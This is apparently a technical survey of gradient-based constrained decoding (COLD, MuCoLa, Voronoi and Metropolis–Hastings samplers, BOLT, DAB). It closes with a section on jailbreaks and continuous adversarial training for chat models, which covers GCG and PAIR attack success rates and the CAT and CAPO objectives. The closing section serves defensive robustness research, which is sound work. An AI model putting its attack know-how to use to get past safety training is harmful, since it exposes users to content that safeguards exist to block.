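*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied Langevin dynamics to sequences of logits. One of its tasks was abductive reasoning, the story gap-filling problem that DeLorean addressed. The energy for this task is a weighted sum of four terms.

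Two of them concern fluency. One uses GPT2-XL, which reads from left to right, and the other uses a similar model that reads from right to left. The left-to-right term is

$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\pi(j\mid x,\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{t-1})\;\log \text{softmax}(\tilde y_t)_j$$

COLD's fluency term resembles that of Hoang and colleagues, but with the two distributions swapped. If the model gives *cat* a probability of 0.6 and *dog* 0.4, and nothing else depends on that position, the older term is lowest when the soft token is entirely *cat*. COLD's term is lowest when the soft token has the same 0.6 and 0.4 blend, and it grows without limit as the soft token approaches pure *cat*. It therefore favours soft tokens that match the model's uncertainty and cannot by itself lead to a definite word.

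The third term, the future-token term, is the negative log-probability of the story's ending given the soft sentence, the same loss that DeLorean minimised in its backward pass. The fourth is an n-gram term, a differentiable approximation to BLEU that rewards overlap with chosen words, here those that appear in the ending but not in the opening. For a task that requires staying close to an existing sentence, the same term compares pairs and triples of words.

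Unlike MuCoCO, COLD uses fixed weights, which Qin and colleagues chose using development data. The fluency terms share a weight of 0.5, the future-token term gets about 0.48 and the n-gram term about 0.02.

COLD starts from the logits of a greedy continuation and runs 2,000 steps of size 0.1, with noise that shrinks in stages from 1 to 0.01. In theory, Langevin dynamics with this step size needs noise with a constant variance of 0.2, but COLD's noise is below that from step 500 onwards. Most of the run is therefore closer to optimisation than to sampling, and Qin and colleagues describe the schedule as a move from exploration to optimisation.

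### Top-k discretisation

Taking the most probable token at each position produced text that could lack fluency, even with the fluency terms in the energy. COLD instead uses the language model as a filter. Working from left to right, GPT2-XL lists its k most probable next tokens given the words already chosen, and COLD takes whichever of them has the highest logit in the soft sequence:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{j\,\in\,\text{top-}k(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})} \tilde y_{t,j}$$

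For abductive reasoning, COLD sets k to 2 and uses a soft sequence of ten tokens. Choosing between GPT2-XL's two most likely tokens at each position allows only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences. COLD widens the choice a little by adding the keywords to each list of candidates, and GPT2-XL finishes the sentence greedily. The optimised logits therefore select only among text that GPT2-XL would probably have produced anyway. When Qin and colleagues raised k from 2 to 100, the grammar rating fell from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5, and overall coherence stayed between 2.84 and 2.94.

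### How much COLD improved on DeLorean

For each story, COLD generates 16 sentences and selects one by perplexity. Crowdworkers rated the results for 200 stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Grammar | Fits the opening | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 continuation, ending ignored | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DeLorean | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

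COLD scored 2.96 for overall coherence, against 2.87 for DeLorean. This difference is no larger than the variation between ratings of COLD itself. Qin and colleagues had the same full system rated twice more in experiments on its components, and it scored 2.83 and 2.92. None of the comparisons separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of choosing among 16 candidates.

In one story where COLD succeeds, the narrator buys red shoes and ends up with a white pair with no heels. COLD's middle sentence is "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock." DeLorean's sentence has the narrator decide on red shoes, which contradicts the ending.

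The improvement was clearer when the task was to rewrite a story's ending after a change to an earlier event. On a three-point scale, COLD scored 2.12 for coherence and DeLorean 1.92, and their endings were about equally close to the original (1.82 and 1.81). This test used one-sentence endings to save computation. Generating a sample took 33.6 seconds with GPT2-XL.

### MuCoLa: samples that are always real tokens

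MuCoLa combines MuCoCO's thresholds with COLD's noise, and replaces vocabulary-sized vectors with embeddings, which it projects onto the embedding table after every step:

$$\tilde e \leftarrow \text{Proj}\big(\tilde e - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde e) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\;z\big)$$

The factor β, which controls the noise, falls from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps and stays there for up to 150 more. On a 24 GB graphics card, with GPT2-Large and one classifier, Kumar and colleagues could generate 500 tokens using embeddings but only 20 using distributions over the vocabulary.

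Once a text meets all the thresholds, the multipliers fall to zero and the energy is just −log π(y | x). Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the outputs as samples from the original language model that happen to meet the constraints. In COLD, by contrast, the constraint terms keep changing the distribution no matter how well the text already complies.

The noise schedule weakens this argument. Without projection, sampling with this much noise draws from a distribution proportional to exp(−E/β). At β = 0.05, a text whose energy is lower by 1 is about 485 million times as probable, instead of the intended 2.7 times, so the last phase amounts to a search for the most probable text.

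As in the example for PEZ, projection can cancel short steps and leave the text stuck. When this happens, MuCoLa gradually increases the step size for 40 steps and accepts the text as finished only if the text still does not change. If several restarts fail to produce a stable text, MuCoLa returns an ordinary sample from the language model, whether or not it meets the constraints.

### Why low energy could mean garbled text

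Kumar and colleagues introduced the projection because, without it, most low-energy solutions were garbled text. They linked this garbling to earlier findings that neural networks respond unreliably to small changes in input.

The way MuCoLa computes fluency suggests a more specific cause. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so MuCoLa obtains the probability of the next token from its embedding:

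$$\pi(\tilde e_{n+1}\mid \tilde e_1,\dots,\tilde e_n) = \frac{\exp(h\cdot \tilde e_{n+1})}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp(h\cdot e_j)}$$

The denominator covers only real tokens, so the fraction can exceed 1 if the vector in the numerator is free to move. In the three-token example with h = 1, the token *good*, at 1, has a probability of 0.67, but a free vector at 3 gives a fraction of 4.9. An optimiser can lower the energy by moving a vector far from every real embedding, even though the nearest token may make no sense in the sentence. After projection, the vector is always a row of the embedding table, so the fraction is a probability.

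The garbled text is reported only in a footnote without counts, but the report agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that unrestricted vectors optimised better than PEZ's real tokens but gave worse images. Projection prevents only failures caused by vectors that don't correspond to real tokens. MuCoCO produced disfluent sentences even though its models scored real tokens, so a sequence of real words can also satisfy a classifier without being good text.

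### Avoiding toxic text

The main test of MuCoLa used 10,000 harmless prompts that can lead GPT-2 to write something toxic. For each prompt, GPT2-Large wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens. The constraint required the toxicity probability given by a classifier to be below 1%. A separate service, Perspective API, scored the results. The second column of the table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. DExperts, the strongest competitor, adjusts GPT-2's logits using two extra language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text.

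| Method | Probability of toxic output | Average of the worst score per prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| FUDGE | 0.371 | 0.437 | 13.0 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| MuCoLa | 0.088 | 0.308 | 29.9 |

MuCoLa produced toxic text for the fewest prompts, and its perplexity was the closest to GPT-2's. However, its average worst toxicity score was no better than DExperts'. Annotators who compared the two methods on 200 prompts found MuCoLa's text less toxic in 8.5% of judgements and DExperts' less toxic in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. They rated MuCoLa slightly higher for staying on topic.

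Tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the probability of toxic output on 100 prompts from 0.268 to 0.094. Perplexity also fell, from 32.1 to 28.8, so by this measure tightening the constraint did not reduce fluency.

Low perplexity can be misleading, however. When MuCoLa used two sentiment classifiers as constraints, a third classifier rated 96% of its 20-token texts positive, and their perplexity was 28.9, compared with 38.6 for unconstrained GPT-2. But the texts were less varied, with a distinct-trigram score of 0.74 against 0.88. Part of the low perplexity probably comes from safe, repetitive wording.

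### Making sure a keyword appears

A constraint that a certain word must appear is either met or not, so it has no useful gradient. MuCoLa instead computes token probabilities at each position, using a softmax of the negative squared distances between the current vector and all the token embeddings. A Gumbel-softmax sample then picks a position where the keyword is already fairly probable, and the constraint function is the keyword's negative log-probability there.

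Suppose the keyword is *good*. The function is 0.33 if the chosen position holds *good*, 1.55 if it holds *fine*, and 4.33 if it holds *bad*. Projection rules out values in between, so a threshold just above 0.33 is met only when the word is present.

The task in the CommonGen dataset is to write a sentence containing four or five given words. NeuroLogic, in the table, is a form of beam search designed for this kind of task.

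| Method | Keyword coverage | Perplexity | Human fluency rating, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.5 | 2.29 |

The coverage figures may not measure quite the same thing. Kumar and colleagues define coverage as the share of outputs that contain every keyword, while COLD's 94.5% is the average share of keywords present. In *BOLT*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) measured the average share for both methods and found almost the same gap (99.8% for MuCoLa and 94.7% for COLD).

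Sentences with high coverage of the required words could still make no sense. Given *hand*, *sink*, *soap* and *wash*, COLD generated "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients." One of MuCoLa's sentences begins "The bean pour bowl roast is a machine". Human readers preferred NeuroLogic's sentences to those from COLD and MuCoLa, although MuCoLa's had lower perplexity.

Keyword constraints worked better in translation, where the source sentence already implies the keywords. On 414 English sentences with prescribed German terms, MuCoLa included every term, while unconstrained translation included 85.3% of them. BLEU was about the same (33.1 and 32.9).

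### Speed, length and conflicting demands

Kumar and colleagues estimate that MuCoLa is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary decoding, because every update requires a forward and a backward pass. In Liu and colleagues' tests, MuCoLa produced 0.80 tokens per second and COLD produced 2.04. At those rates, a 20-token sentence takes about 25 seconds with MuCoLa and 10 seconds with COLD.

All three methods fix the length of the optimised text in advance. Trying several lengths multiplies the computation, and if the language model finishes the sentence, the last part is not optimised.

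Longer texts also tend to be repetitive. At 50 tokens, one of MuCoLa's positive continuations of "Once upon a time" includes "the people were the most kind, the people were the most just". Language models often give repeated phrases a high probability, and MuCoLa searches for high-probability text. Ordinary sampling tends to produce less repetition because it draws each token at random.

Constraints can also conflict. When Kumar and colleagues asked MuCoLa for positive text containing a word typical of negative text, or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time. A person could write many such sentences, for instance about a disaster that everyone survived. The failures may therefore be due more to the classifiers and the search than to the task, though Kumar and colleagues attribute them to incompatible constraints.

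Liu and colleagues' comparison also casts doubt on MuCoLa's fluency. On 1,000 toxicity prompts, they measured a perplexity of 35.1 for MuCoLa and 6.6 for plain GPT-2, a far larger difference than in the original experiments. They were promoting a competing method, BOLT, but had help from one of MuCoLa's authors in reproducing its results. BOLT returns to generating text from left to right. It adds a bias to the language model's logits at each position and tunes these biases with gradients, so the model still predicts every token from the real tokens before it. Annotators chose BOLT's text as the most fluent in 51% of cases, COLD's in 31.5% and MuCoLa's in 17.5%.

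Pynadath and Zhang (2025) argue in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* that sampling in a continuous space causes the poor balance between fluency and constraints. They instead use gradients to choose between real tokens.

### What changed after GPT-2

The largest language model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models were not trained to follow instructions, so a user could not simply ask them for polite or positive text, as is possible with newer models. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared plain requests with four left-to-right control methods, including FUDGE and DExperts, on models of about 7 billion parameters.

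Asking Mistral 7B Instruct for a positive continuation produced text with an average sentiment rating of 8.11 out of 10, compared with 7.53 for the best control method on that model and 8.04 for continuations written by one of the researchers. For avoiding toxicity, the ratings were 7.86, 7.48 and 7.92 respectively. Ashok and Póczos did not test COLD or MuCoLa, but sentiment and toxicity were two of MuCoLa's main tasks. Prompting also requires no gradients, classifier or fixed length.

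*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) still lists continuous optimisation among the ways to enforce constraints, alongside prompting and letting a model reason before it answers. Continuous optimisation can use constraints that the writer of a prompt could not describe, because its energy function can include any differentiable score, even one that exists only as the output of a trained network, such as a reward model.

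## Whether the samplers draw from the distribution they define, 2023–2025

COLD and MuCoLa use noisy gradient steps to try to sample texts from the distribution defined by an energy function. In *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) showed that neither method draws texts with the intended probabilities, however long it runs. They call a sampler faithful if its long-run distribution is the target distribution over text. Users control the output through the energy function, so if a sampler draws from some other distribution, changing a constraint's weight may not have the effect that the formula implies.

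### Two tokens that can be −1 or +1

Suppose a text has two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each with the embedding −1 or +1, and the energy is −x₁x₂. The two texts whose tokens agree have energy −1 and the two whose tokens differ have energy +1. The tokens therefore agree with probability

$$\frac{2e^{1}}{2e^{1}+2e^{-1}} \approx 0.881$$

Langevin dynamics requires vectors that can move freely, so a continuous sampler treats exp(x₁x₂) as an unnormalised density over the whole plane. Along the line x₁ = x₂ = t, this function equals exp(t²), which grows without limit. Its integral over the plane is infinite, so there is no distribution to sample from.

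Keeping both coordinates between −1 and +1 makes the total finite. Du and colleagues note that COLD avoids an infinite total in a similar way, because a weighted average of embeddings can't leave the region between them. But the distribution is still wrong, because the coordinates have the same sign with probability only 0.623 over this square. Most of the square's area is away from the corners, and there the product x₁x₂ is small, so the energy differs little between matching and opposite signs.

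Rounding to the nearest token introduces another error. In an example from Du and colleagues, *water* and *beer* have equal energy, so they should be equally common. A continuous sampler lands near each word about equally often, but *beer* has slang synonyms close by, so rounding turns some of the vectors near it into *booze* or *hooch*. The sampler may therefore produce *beer* several times less often than *water*.

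### MuCoLa uses the slope of the energy but not its value

MuCoLa returns to real tokens after every step, so it never needs a density over the plane. However, each step depends only on the energy's gradient at the current tokens. MuCoLa therefore behaves identically under two energies with the same gradients at every real token, even if they define very different distributions.

Suppose a single token can be −1 or +1, with energy 3x − x³. The slope, 3 − 3x², is zero at both values, so MuCoLa chooses each half the time. But the energies are −2 and 2, so −1 should be about 55 times as probable as +1.

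The two-token case is small enough to calculate MuCoLa's long-run behaviour exactly. The tokens should agree 88% of the time, but with the standard amount of Langevin noise they agree only 73% to 78% of the time, depending on the step size.

Du and colleagues ran a similar test on five tokens arranged in a ring, with an energy of −0.42 times the sum of the products of neighbouring tokens. Only 32 texts are possible, so they could compute the target distribution exactly. They also computed MuCoLa's long-run distribution exactly and estimated a COLD-like sampler's from a million samples. The COLD-like sampler's distribution was far from the target, while MuCoLa's was fairly close for some step sizes but correct for none. They suggest this difference may explain why MuCoLa generates better text than COLD.

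### Structured Voronoi Sampling

An earlier attempt at a correct sampler designed the continuous density so that rounding would give the right answer. Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (SVS), divide the embedding space into Voronoi cells, each the region of vectors nearest to one token. They spread the token's probability p_m over its cell C_m with a Gaussian φ_m:

$$\text{density}(v) = p_m\,\frac{\varphi_m(v)}{\int_{C_m}\varphi_m(u)\,du}\qquad\text{for } v \text{ in } C_m$$

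The integral in the denominator makes the density integrate to exactly p_m over the cell. Drawing a vector from this density and moving it to the nearest token therefore selects each token with the right probability.

SVS draws the vectors using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the vector as the position of a particle, gives it a random momentum and simulates its motion over the energy surface for several steps. It can move much further between samples than Langevin dynamics, which takes only one such step. The energy jumps at the border between cells, so Amini and colleagues used a variant that handles these jumps, and they proved that the sampler has the correct long-run distribution.

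The proof assumes that the integral is known. The cells have as many dimensions as the embeddings, which is 768 even for the smallest GPT-2, and nobody can compute such integrals at that size. The SVS implementation omits the scaling factors, which is correct only if all the cells have equal volume. All three SVS authors also worked on the paper that points out this problem.

Suppose the earlier tokens *bad*, *fine* and *good*, at −1, 0 and 1, are equally probable and each has a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred on its embedding. The cell of *fine* is narrow and holds 38% of its Gaussian, while the other two cells each hold 69% of theirs. Without the scaling factors, the sampler produces *fine* 22% of the time and each of the others 39% of the time, instead of a third each. In the ring of five tokens, the cells are equal by symmetry, so SVS is exact, and it came closest to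 the target overall.

### The Metropolis–Hastings correction

A standard way to make a sampler faithful is to let it propose a change and then decide at random whether to keep it. If q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing text y′ from text y, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \exp\big(E(y)-E(y')\big)\,\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps y. The exponential is the ratio of the two texts' target probabilities, in which the unknown total Z cancels. The ratio of proposal probabilities compensates for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than the other.

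In the two-token case, suppose that each proposal flips one token chosen at random, so the proposal probabilities cancel too. The rule always accepts a flip that makes the tokens agree, because it lowers the energy by 2. It accepts the opposite flip with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. In the long run, the chain makes equally many moves in each direction, so it must spend 1/0.135, or 7.4, times as long in agreement as in disagreement. The tokens therefore agree with probability 0.881, the same as under the target distribution.

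Adding this rule to MuCoLa would make it sample from the distribution it defines, but the rule requires the probability of each proposal. In MuCoLa, this is the probability that a noisy vector lands in a particular token's Voronoi cell, which is the same kind of integral that SVS requires. Du and colleagues tried recent algorithms for approximating this integral and found that they barely worked beyond 100 dimensions.

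### Two faithful samplers for text

Their solution is to propose real tokens directly, with probabilities that are easy to calculate. Let e be the embeddings of the current text, e′ those of a proposed text and g the gradient of the energy at e. The main sampler, p-NCG, proposes texts with probability

$$q(y'\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\, g\cdot(e'-e)\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert e'-e\rVert_p^p\Big)$$

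The first term is half of HotFlip's linear estimate of the change in energy, with the sign reversed so that lower energy is more likely. That estimate is unreliable for distant tokens, so the second term makes them less likely, and α controls how far the sampler tends to move. The formula separates into one softmax over the vocabulary for each position, which lets p-NCG change many tokens at once. The sampler never rounds a vector, so nearby synonyms don't take probability from *beer* in particular.

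Du and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences (p = 1) because, with squared distance (p = 2), a few large coordinates dominated the penalty and the correction rejected most proposals.

They also prove that for quadratic energies, such as the one in the ring, p-NCG approaches the right distribution without any correction as α shrinks to zero, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with 1/α. Sampling with small steps would take far too long in practice, so the sampler needs larger steps and the correction.

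The other sampler, Gibbs with Langevin (GwL), changes one position at a time and never proposes the token already there. This helps late in a run, when p-NCG changes at most one token per step and proposes no change about 15% of the time. The best results came from a hybrid that starts with p-NCG and switches to GwL.

As a basic test, Du and colleagues started from 20 random tokens and sampled from GPT-2 without constraints. With p-NCG and GwL, the average energy quickly reached that of text GPT-2 generates normally, while MuCoLa's levelled off above it. A faithful sampler must reach the normal energy, but reaching it doesn't prove that a sampler is faithful. Du and colleagues wrongly describe that energy as the lowest possible average, reached only by a correct sampler. A method that always returned GPT-2's most probable text would have a lower average energy without being a correct sampler.

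### Control and fluency with faithful samplers

Du and colleagues then used GPT-2 to generate restaurant reviews about one of seven types of food, and text with positive or negative sentiment. Each text had 15 tokens. A classifier that was not used in the energy checked whether each text matched the requested food type or sentiment.

| Method | On topic | Perplexity, topic | Right sentiment | Perplexity, sentiment | Distinct trigrams, sentiment |
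|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 | 55% | 21.3 | 0.71 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 57% | 24.3 | 0.70 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 66% | 85.7 | 0.53 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 | 84% | 32.7 | 0.41 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 92% | 39.0 | 0.98 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99% | 5.2 | 96% | 23.6 | 0.97 |

The hybrid gave the best control on both tasks, with perplexity close to that of plain GPT-2. The samples were small, however, with 140 texts per method for topics and 120 for sentiment.

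The energy weighted the classifier's log-probability by 25 for every sampler. Under the target distribution, a text the classifier rates at 90% is therefore about 14 times less probable than an equally fluent one rated at 100%, so the target itself imposes very strong control.

Another task fixed three words at given positions and asked GPT-2 to fill in the rest. One example requires *shown*, *could* and *far* as the fourth, seventh and tenth tokens. The hybrid's texts had an average perplexity of 55.1, compared with 77.2 for SVS and 95.4 for MuCoLa. The human sentences that supplied the required words scored 57.4. All the samplers kept those words in place, so this task isolates fluency better than the other tasks do. It also suits methods that revise a whole text, because a model writing from left to right has to account for required words it hasn't reached.

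### BOLT: gradients around ordinary decoding

BOLT, the left-to-right method from Liu and colleagues, doesn't attempt to sample from the energy's distribution. It writes a complete text greedily, scores it, adjusts its biases by gradient descent and writes the text again. At position t of a text of length L, it chooses the token with the highest value of

$$z_t + \Big(1-\frac{t}{L}\Big)\,b_t$$

where z_t holds the language model's logits and b_t the bias. The weight on the bias falls along the text because a change to an early token already affects everything after it. To save memory, BOLT optimises 1,280 numbers per position and converts them to a full set of biases with the language model's output layer.

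The energy combines the constraint with a small fluency term. BOLT computes it on real tokens and uses the straight-through estimator to send the gradient back through the whole generation process. For sentiment, it repeats this at most eight times and keeps the text with the lowest energy. Liu and colleagues compared it with a default COLD run of up to 400 iterations.

On sentiment, BOLT generated 13.8 tokens per second, about 7 times as many as COLD and 17 times as many as MuCoLa. Annotators chose its text as the most fluent in 74.4% of cases. One of MuCoLa's positive continuations reads "The chicken, is a perfect, and very, very, very, very". But MuCoLa's texts conveyed the intended sentiment in 65.0% of human judgements, compared with 56.7% for BOLT.

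BOLT's advantage in fluency disappears when the constraint requires many changes. On the CommonGen keyword task, it needed up to 100 rounds of optimisation, and its perplexity was 34.6, compared with 25.9 for MuCoLa and 18.6 for COLD. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the long optimisation, which disrupts the language model's choices. Generating text from left to right thus protects fluency only while the biases are small enough for the model's predictions to influence the output.

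### Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing

Pynadath and Zhang kept BOLT's left-to-right generation but replaced its continuous biases with a second sequence of real tokens. Their method, Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB), defines a joint distribution over a response Y and a guide sequence B:

$$P(Y,B\mid X)\;\propto\;\pi(Y\mid X,B)\,\exp\big(f(B)\big)$$

Here X is the prompt, and f is higher when the text better meets the constraint. The guide must satisfy the constraint but can be ungrammatical, because the user sees only the response.

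DAB alternates between updating the guide and the response. It starts with an ordinary greedy response and copies it into the guide. One backward pass through the constraint function gives a derivative G_ij for every token j at every position i. DAB then draws a new guide token at each position from a softmax in which the current token scores 0 and every other token scores G_ij/τ, with temperature τ = 0.1. Only the language model's 250 most likely tokens are candidates.

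The language model then writes a new response, with a penalty on tokens far from the guide:

$$y_i = \arg\max_j\Big(z_{ij} - w_i\,r_i\,\lVert e_j-e_{b_i}\rVert^2\Big)$$

The factor r_i scales the penalties to the same overall size as the logits, and w_i decreases along the text, as in BOLT. When the guide contains *superb*, the model can write *excellent* if that fits the sentence better. DAB copies the new response into the guide and repeats the process, for 20 rounds on sentiment and toxicity and 200 on keywords. It returns the response that best met the constraint.

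Pynadath and Zhang compared it with earlier methods on all three tasks. The sentiment column gives the average probability of positive sentiment according to a separate classifier, and the toxicity column gives the average of each prompt's worst score.

| Method | Positive sentiment | Perplexity | Worst toxicity | Perplexity | Keyword included | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.670 | 15.9 | 0.266 | 38.9 | 100% | 242.0 |
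| MuCoLa | 0.899 | 34.8 | 0.269 | 58.0 | 100% | 475.3 |
| BOLT | 0.878 | 9.9 | 0.264 | 27.3 | 99.1% | 32.0 |
| DAB | 0.975 | 11.8 | 0.211 | 25.6 | 99.0% | 23.4 |

DAB gave stronger control than BOLT on sentiment and toxicity at a similar level of fluency. Its worst outputs were less toxic than BOLT's, but 6.8% of texts counted as toxic with either method. On keywords, the two left-to-right methods, BOLT and DAB, differed more from COLD and MuCoLa than from each other. COLD and MuCoLa always included a keyword, but their texts averaged only 0.21 and 0.25 on a grammar classifier, against 0.71 for BOLT and 0.73 for DAB.

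DAB generated 23.2 tokens per second and BOLT 9.5. BOLT has to backpropagate through every step of generation, while DAB needs only the gradient of the constraint function. However, these figures include tokens from drafts that the method later discards. Pynadath and Zhang gave DAB about twice as many rounds as BOLT to make the total time similar, so DAB achieved the improvements in the table in roughly the same time as BOLT, not half the time.

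Pynadath and Zhang credit DAB's results to moving between real tokens. Over 50 rounds, DAB kept changing many tokens, while BOLT changed fewer and fewer and its text became less fluent. But DAB also uses a different constraint function for sentiment, the difference between the classifier's two logits instead of a log-probability. They found that this function gave DAB more useful gradients but did not substantially help BOLT, so part of DAB's advantage may depend on this choice.

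Although DAB's derivation uses the language of sampling, in practice it is a randomised search guided by gradients rather than a faithful sampler. It picks the highest-scoring token when writing the response, has no Metropolis–Hastings step and keeps only the best result. Its guide update is also an approximation that ignores how probable the response would be under the new guide.

### Does faithfulness explain the better text?

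DAB's results show that a method can improve control and fluency without being faithful. Du and colleagues say that faithful samplers need not produce better text. An unfaithful sampler may get close to its own distribution sooner, and its bias may happen to offset flaws in the energy function.

Their results also suggest that how quickly a sampler converges matters as much as its long-run distribution. The hybrid and p-NCG alone target the same distribution, so they would produce equally fluent text if both ran long enough. But after 10,000 steps on the sentiment task, their perplexities were 23.6 and 39.0, so at least one was still far from its long-run distribution. A version of SVS that uses Langevin dynamics scored 26.8, so its text was more fluent than p-NCG's even though its long-run distribution is wrong.

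The Metropolis–Hastings correction could help simply because it computes the energy of each proposed text and usually rejects changes that make the text much worse, whereas MuCoLa accepts every step. Rejecting bad changes would be useful even in a run too short to reach the target distribution. Testing p-NCG with and without the correction on the control tasks would help settle this, but the published results include only the corrected version.

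BOLT and DAB have a different safeguard. The language model rewrites the text after every update, so a bad gradient update is weighed against the model's own prediction at each position. This probably explains much of their fluency, especially on the keyword task, where COLD and MuCoLa leave the keyword wherever the optimiser puts it.

No study here compares DAB or BOLT with the faithful samplers, and comparing scores between papers is unreliable. MuCoLa's average perplexity on sentiment control was 11.4 in the tests by Liu and colleagues, 34.8 in those by Pynadath and Zhang, and 85.7 in those by Du and colleagues. The tests used different prompts, text lengths and ways of computing perplexity, which can affect the scores more than the choice of method does.

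Faithfulness is more clearly useful when someone needs many texts in the right proportions, such as a representative set of the reviews a model would write about Italian food. A search for the best-scoring text can't provide that. The hybrid's sentiment texts were much more varied than those from SVS, with distinct-trigram scores of 0.97 and 0.41. For a user who wants one good answer, the quality of the energy and the speed of the search matter more, since a faithful sampler will reproduce any bias toward bad text in the energy.

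## Soft-token perturbations in safety training, 2023–2026

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers have used soft token optimisation for both. They reused energy-based decoding to attack safety-trained models. Relaxed attacks, once thought too weak to work on chat models, became effective when researchers controlled the relaxation error.

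Adversarial training is one of the main defences against adversarial inputs. Researchers used it earlier on text classifiers, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) extends the discussion to reward models. For a chat model, developers adversarially modify harmful requests during training and teach the model to refuse them. Perturbing the requests' embeddings keeps the compute manageable, and the perturbed vectors don't have to be converted to text. But users send text, so the defence works only if resistance to perturbed embeddings carries over to text attacks.

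### Why searching for text is too slow

An attack on one version of a model may fail after a few training updates, so adversarial training generates new attacks as the model changes. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found that preparing all the attacks in advance instead raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%.

Every new text attack requires a search. The best-known gradient-guided search, GCG, runs the model on hundreds of candidate texts at each step, and a complete attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for chat models, runs only five GCG steps per training example, but these still require 2,570 forward and backward passes.

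In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which take 20 passes. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needed 234,000 passes per training run, compared with 165.6 million for R2D2. The difference in hardware time was smaller. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Dékány and colleagues list 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT, or roughly $192 and $20.

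### The objective and its bound

Let e(x) be the embeddings of a harmful request x, and δ a perturbation with one vector δᵢ for each token. Adversarial training solves a min–max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal L_\theta\big(e(x)+\delta\big)\Big] \qquad\text{with } \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every token } i$$

The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise that worst-case loss.

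In CAT, each harmful request comes with a safe reply y⁺, always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful reply y⁻. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ* within the bound that makes y⁻ most probable. Training then minimises

$$-\tfrac12\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\;+\;\tfrac12\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less probable. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so the third term trains it to give helpful answers y_u to ordinary questions x_u. These ordinary examples outnumber the harmful ones seven to one.

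The second term has no lower limit, so the optimiser could keep reducing it at the expense of the other two. In early experiments this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless questions. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut off the first two terms once they are low enough.

For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, so a 5% perturbation covers less than 4% of the distance between them. CAT therefore doesn't train on anything close to a changed word, let alone an added one. But it shifts every token at once in the most damaging direction it can find, so the combined effect on the model can still be large.

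A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary questions. It compares the model under attack with the original model π₀ on the unperturbed request, and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the safe reply should be favoured over the harmful one by a ratio about 7.4 times larger than in the original model. Exceeding this fixed target raises the loss, which discourages drift towards refusing everything.

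### The first results

Each cell shows the result before and after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

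| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3 → 56.7 | 100% → 99% |
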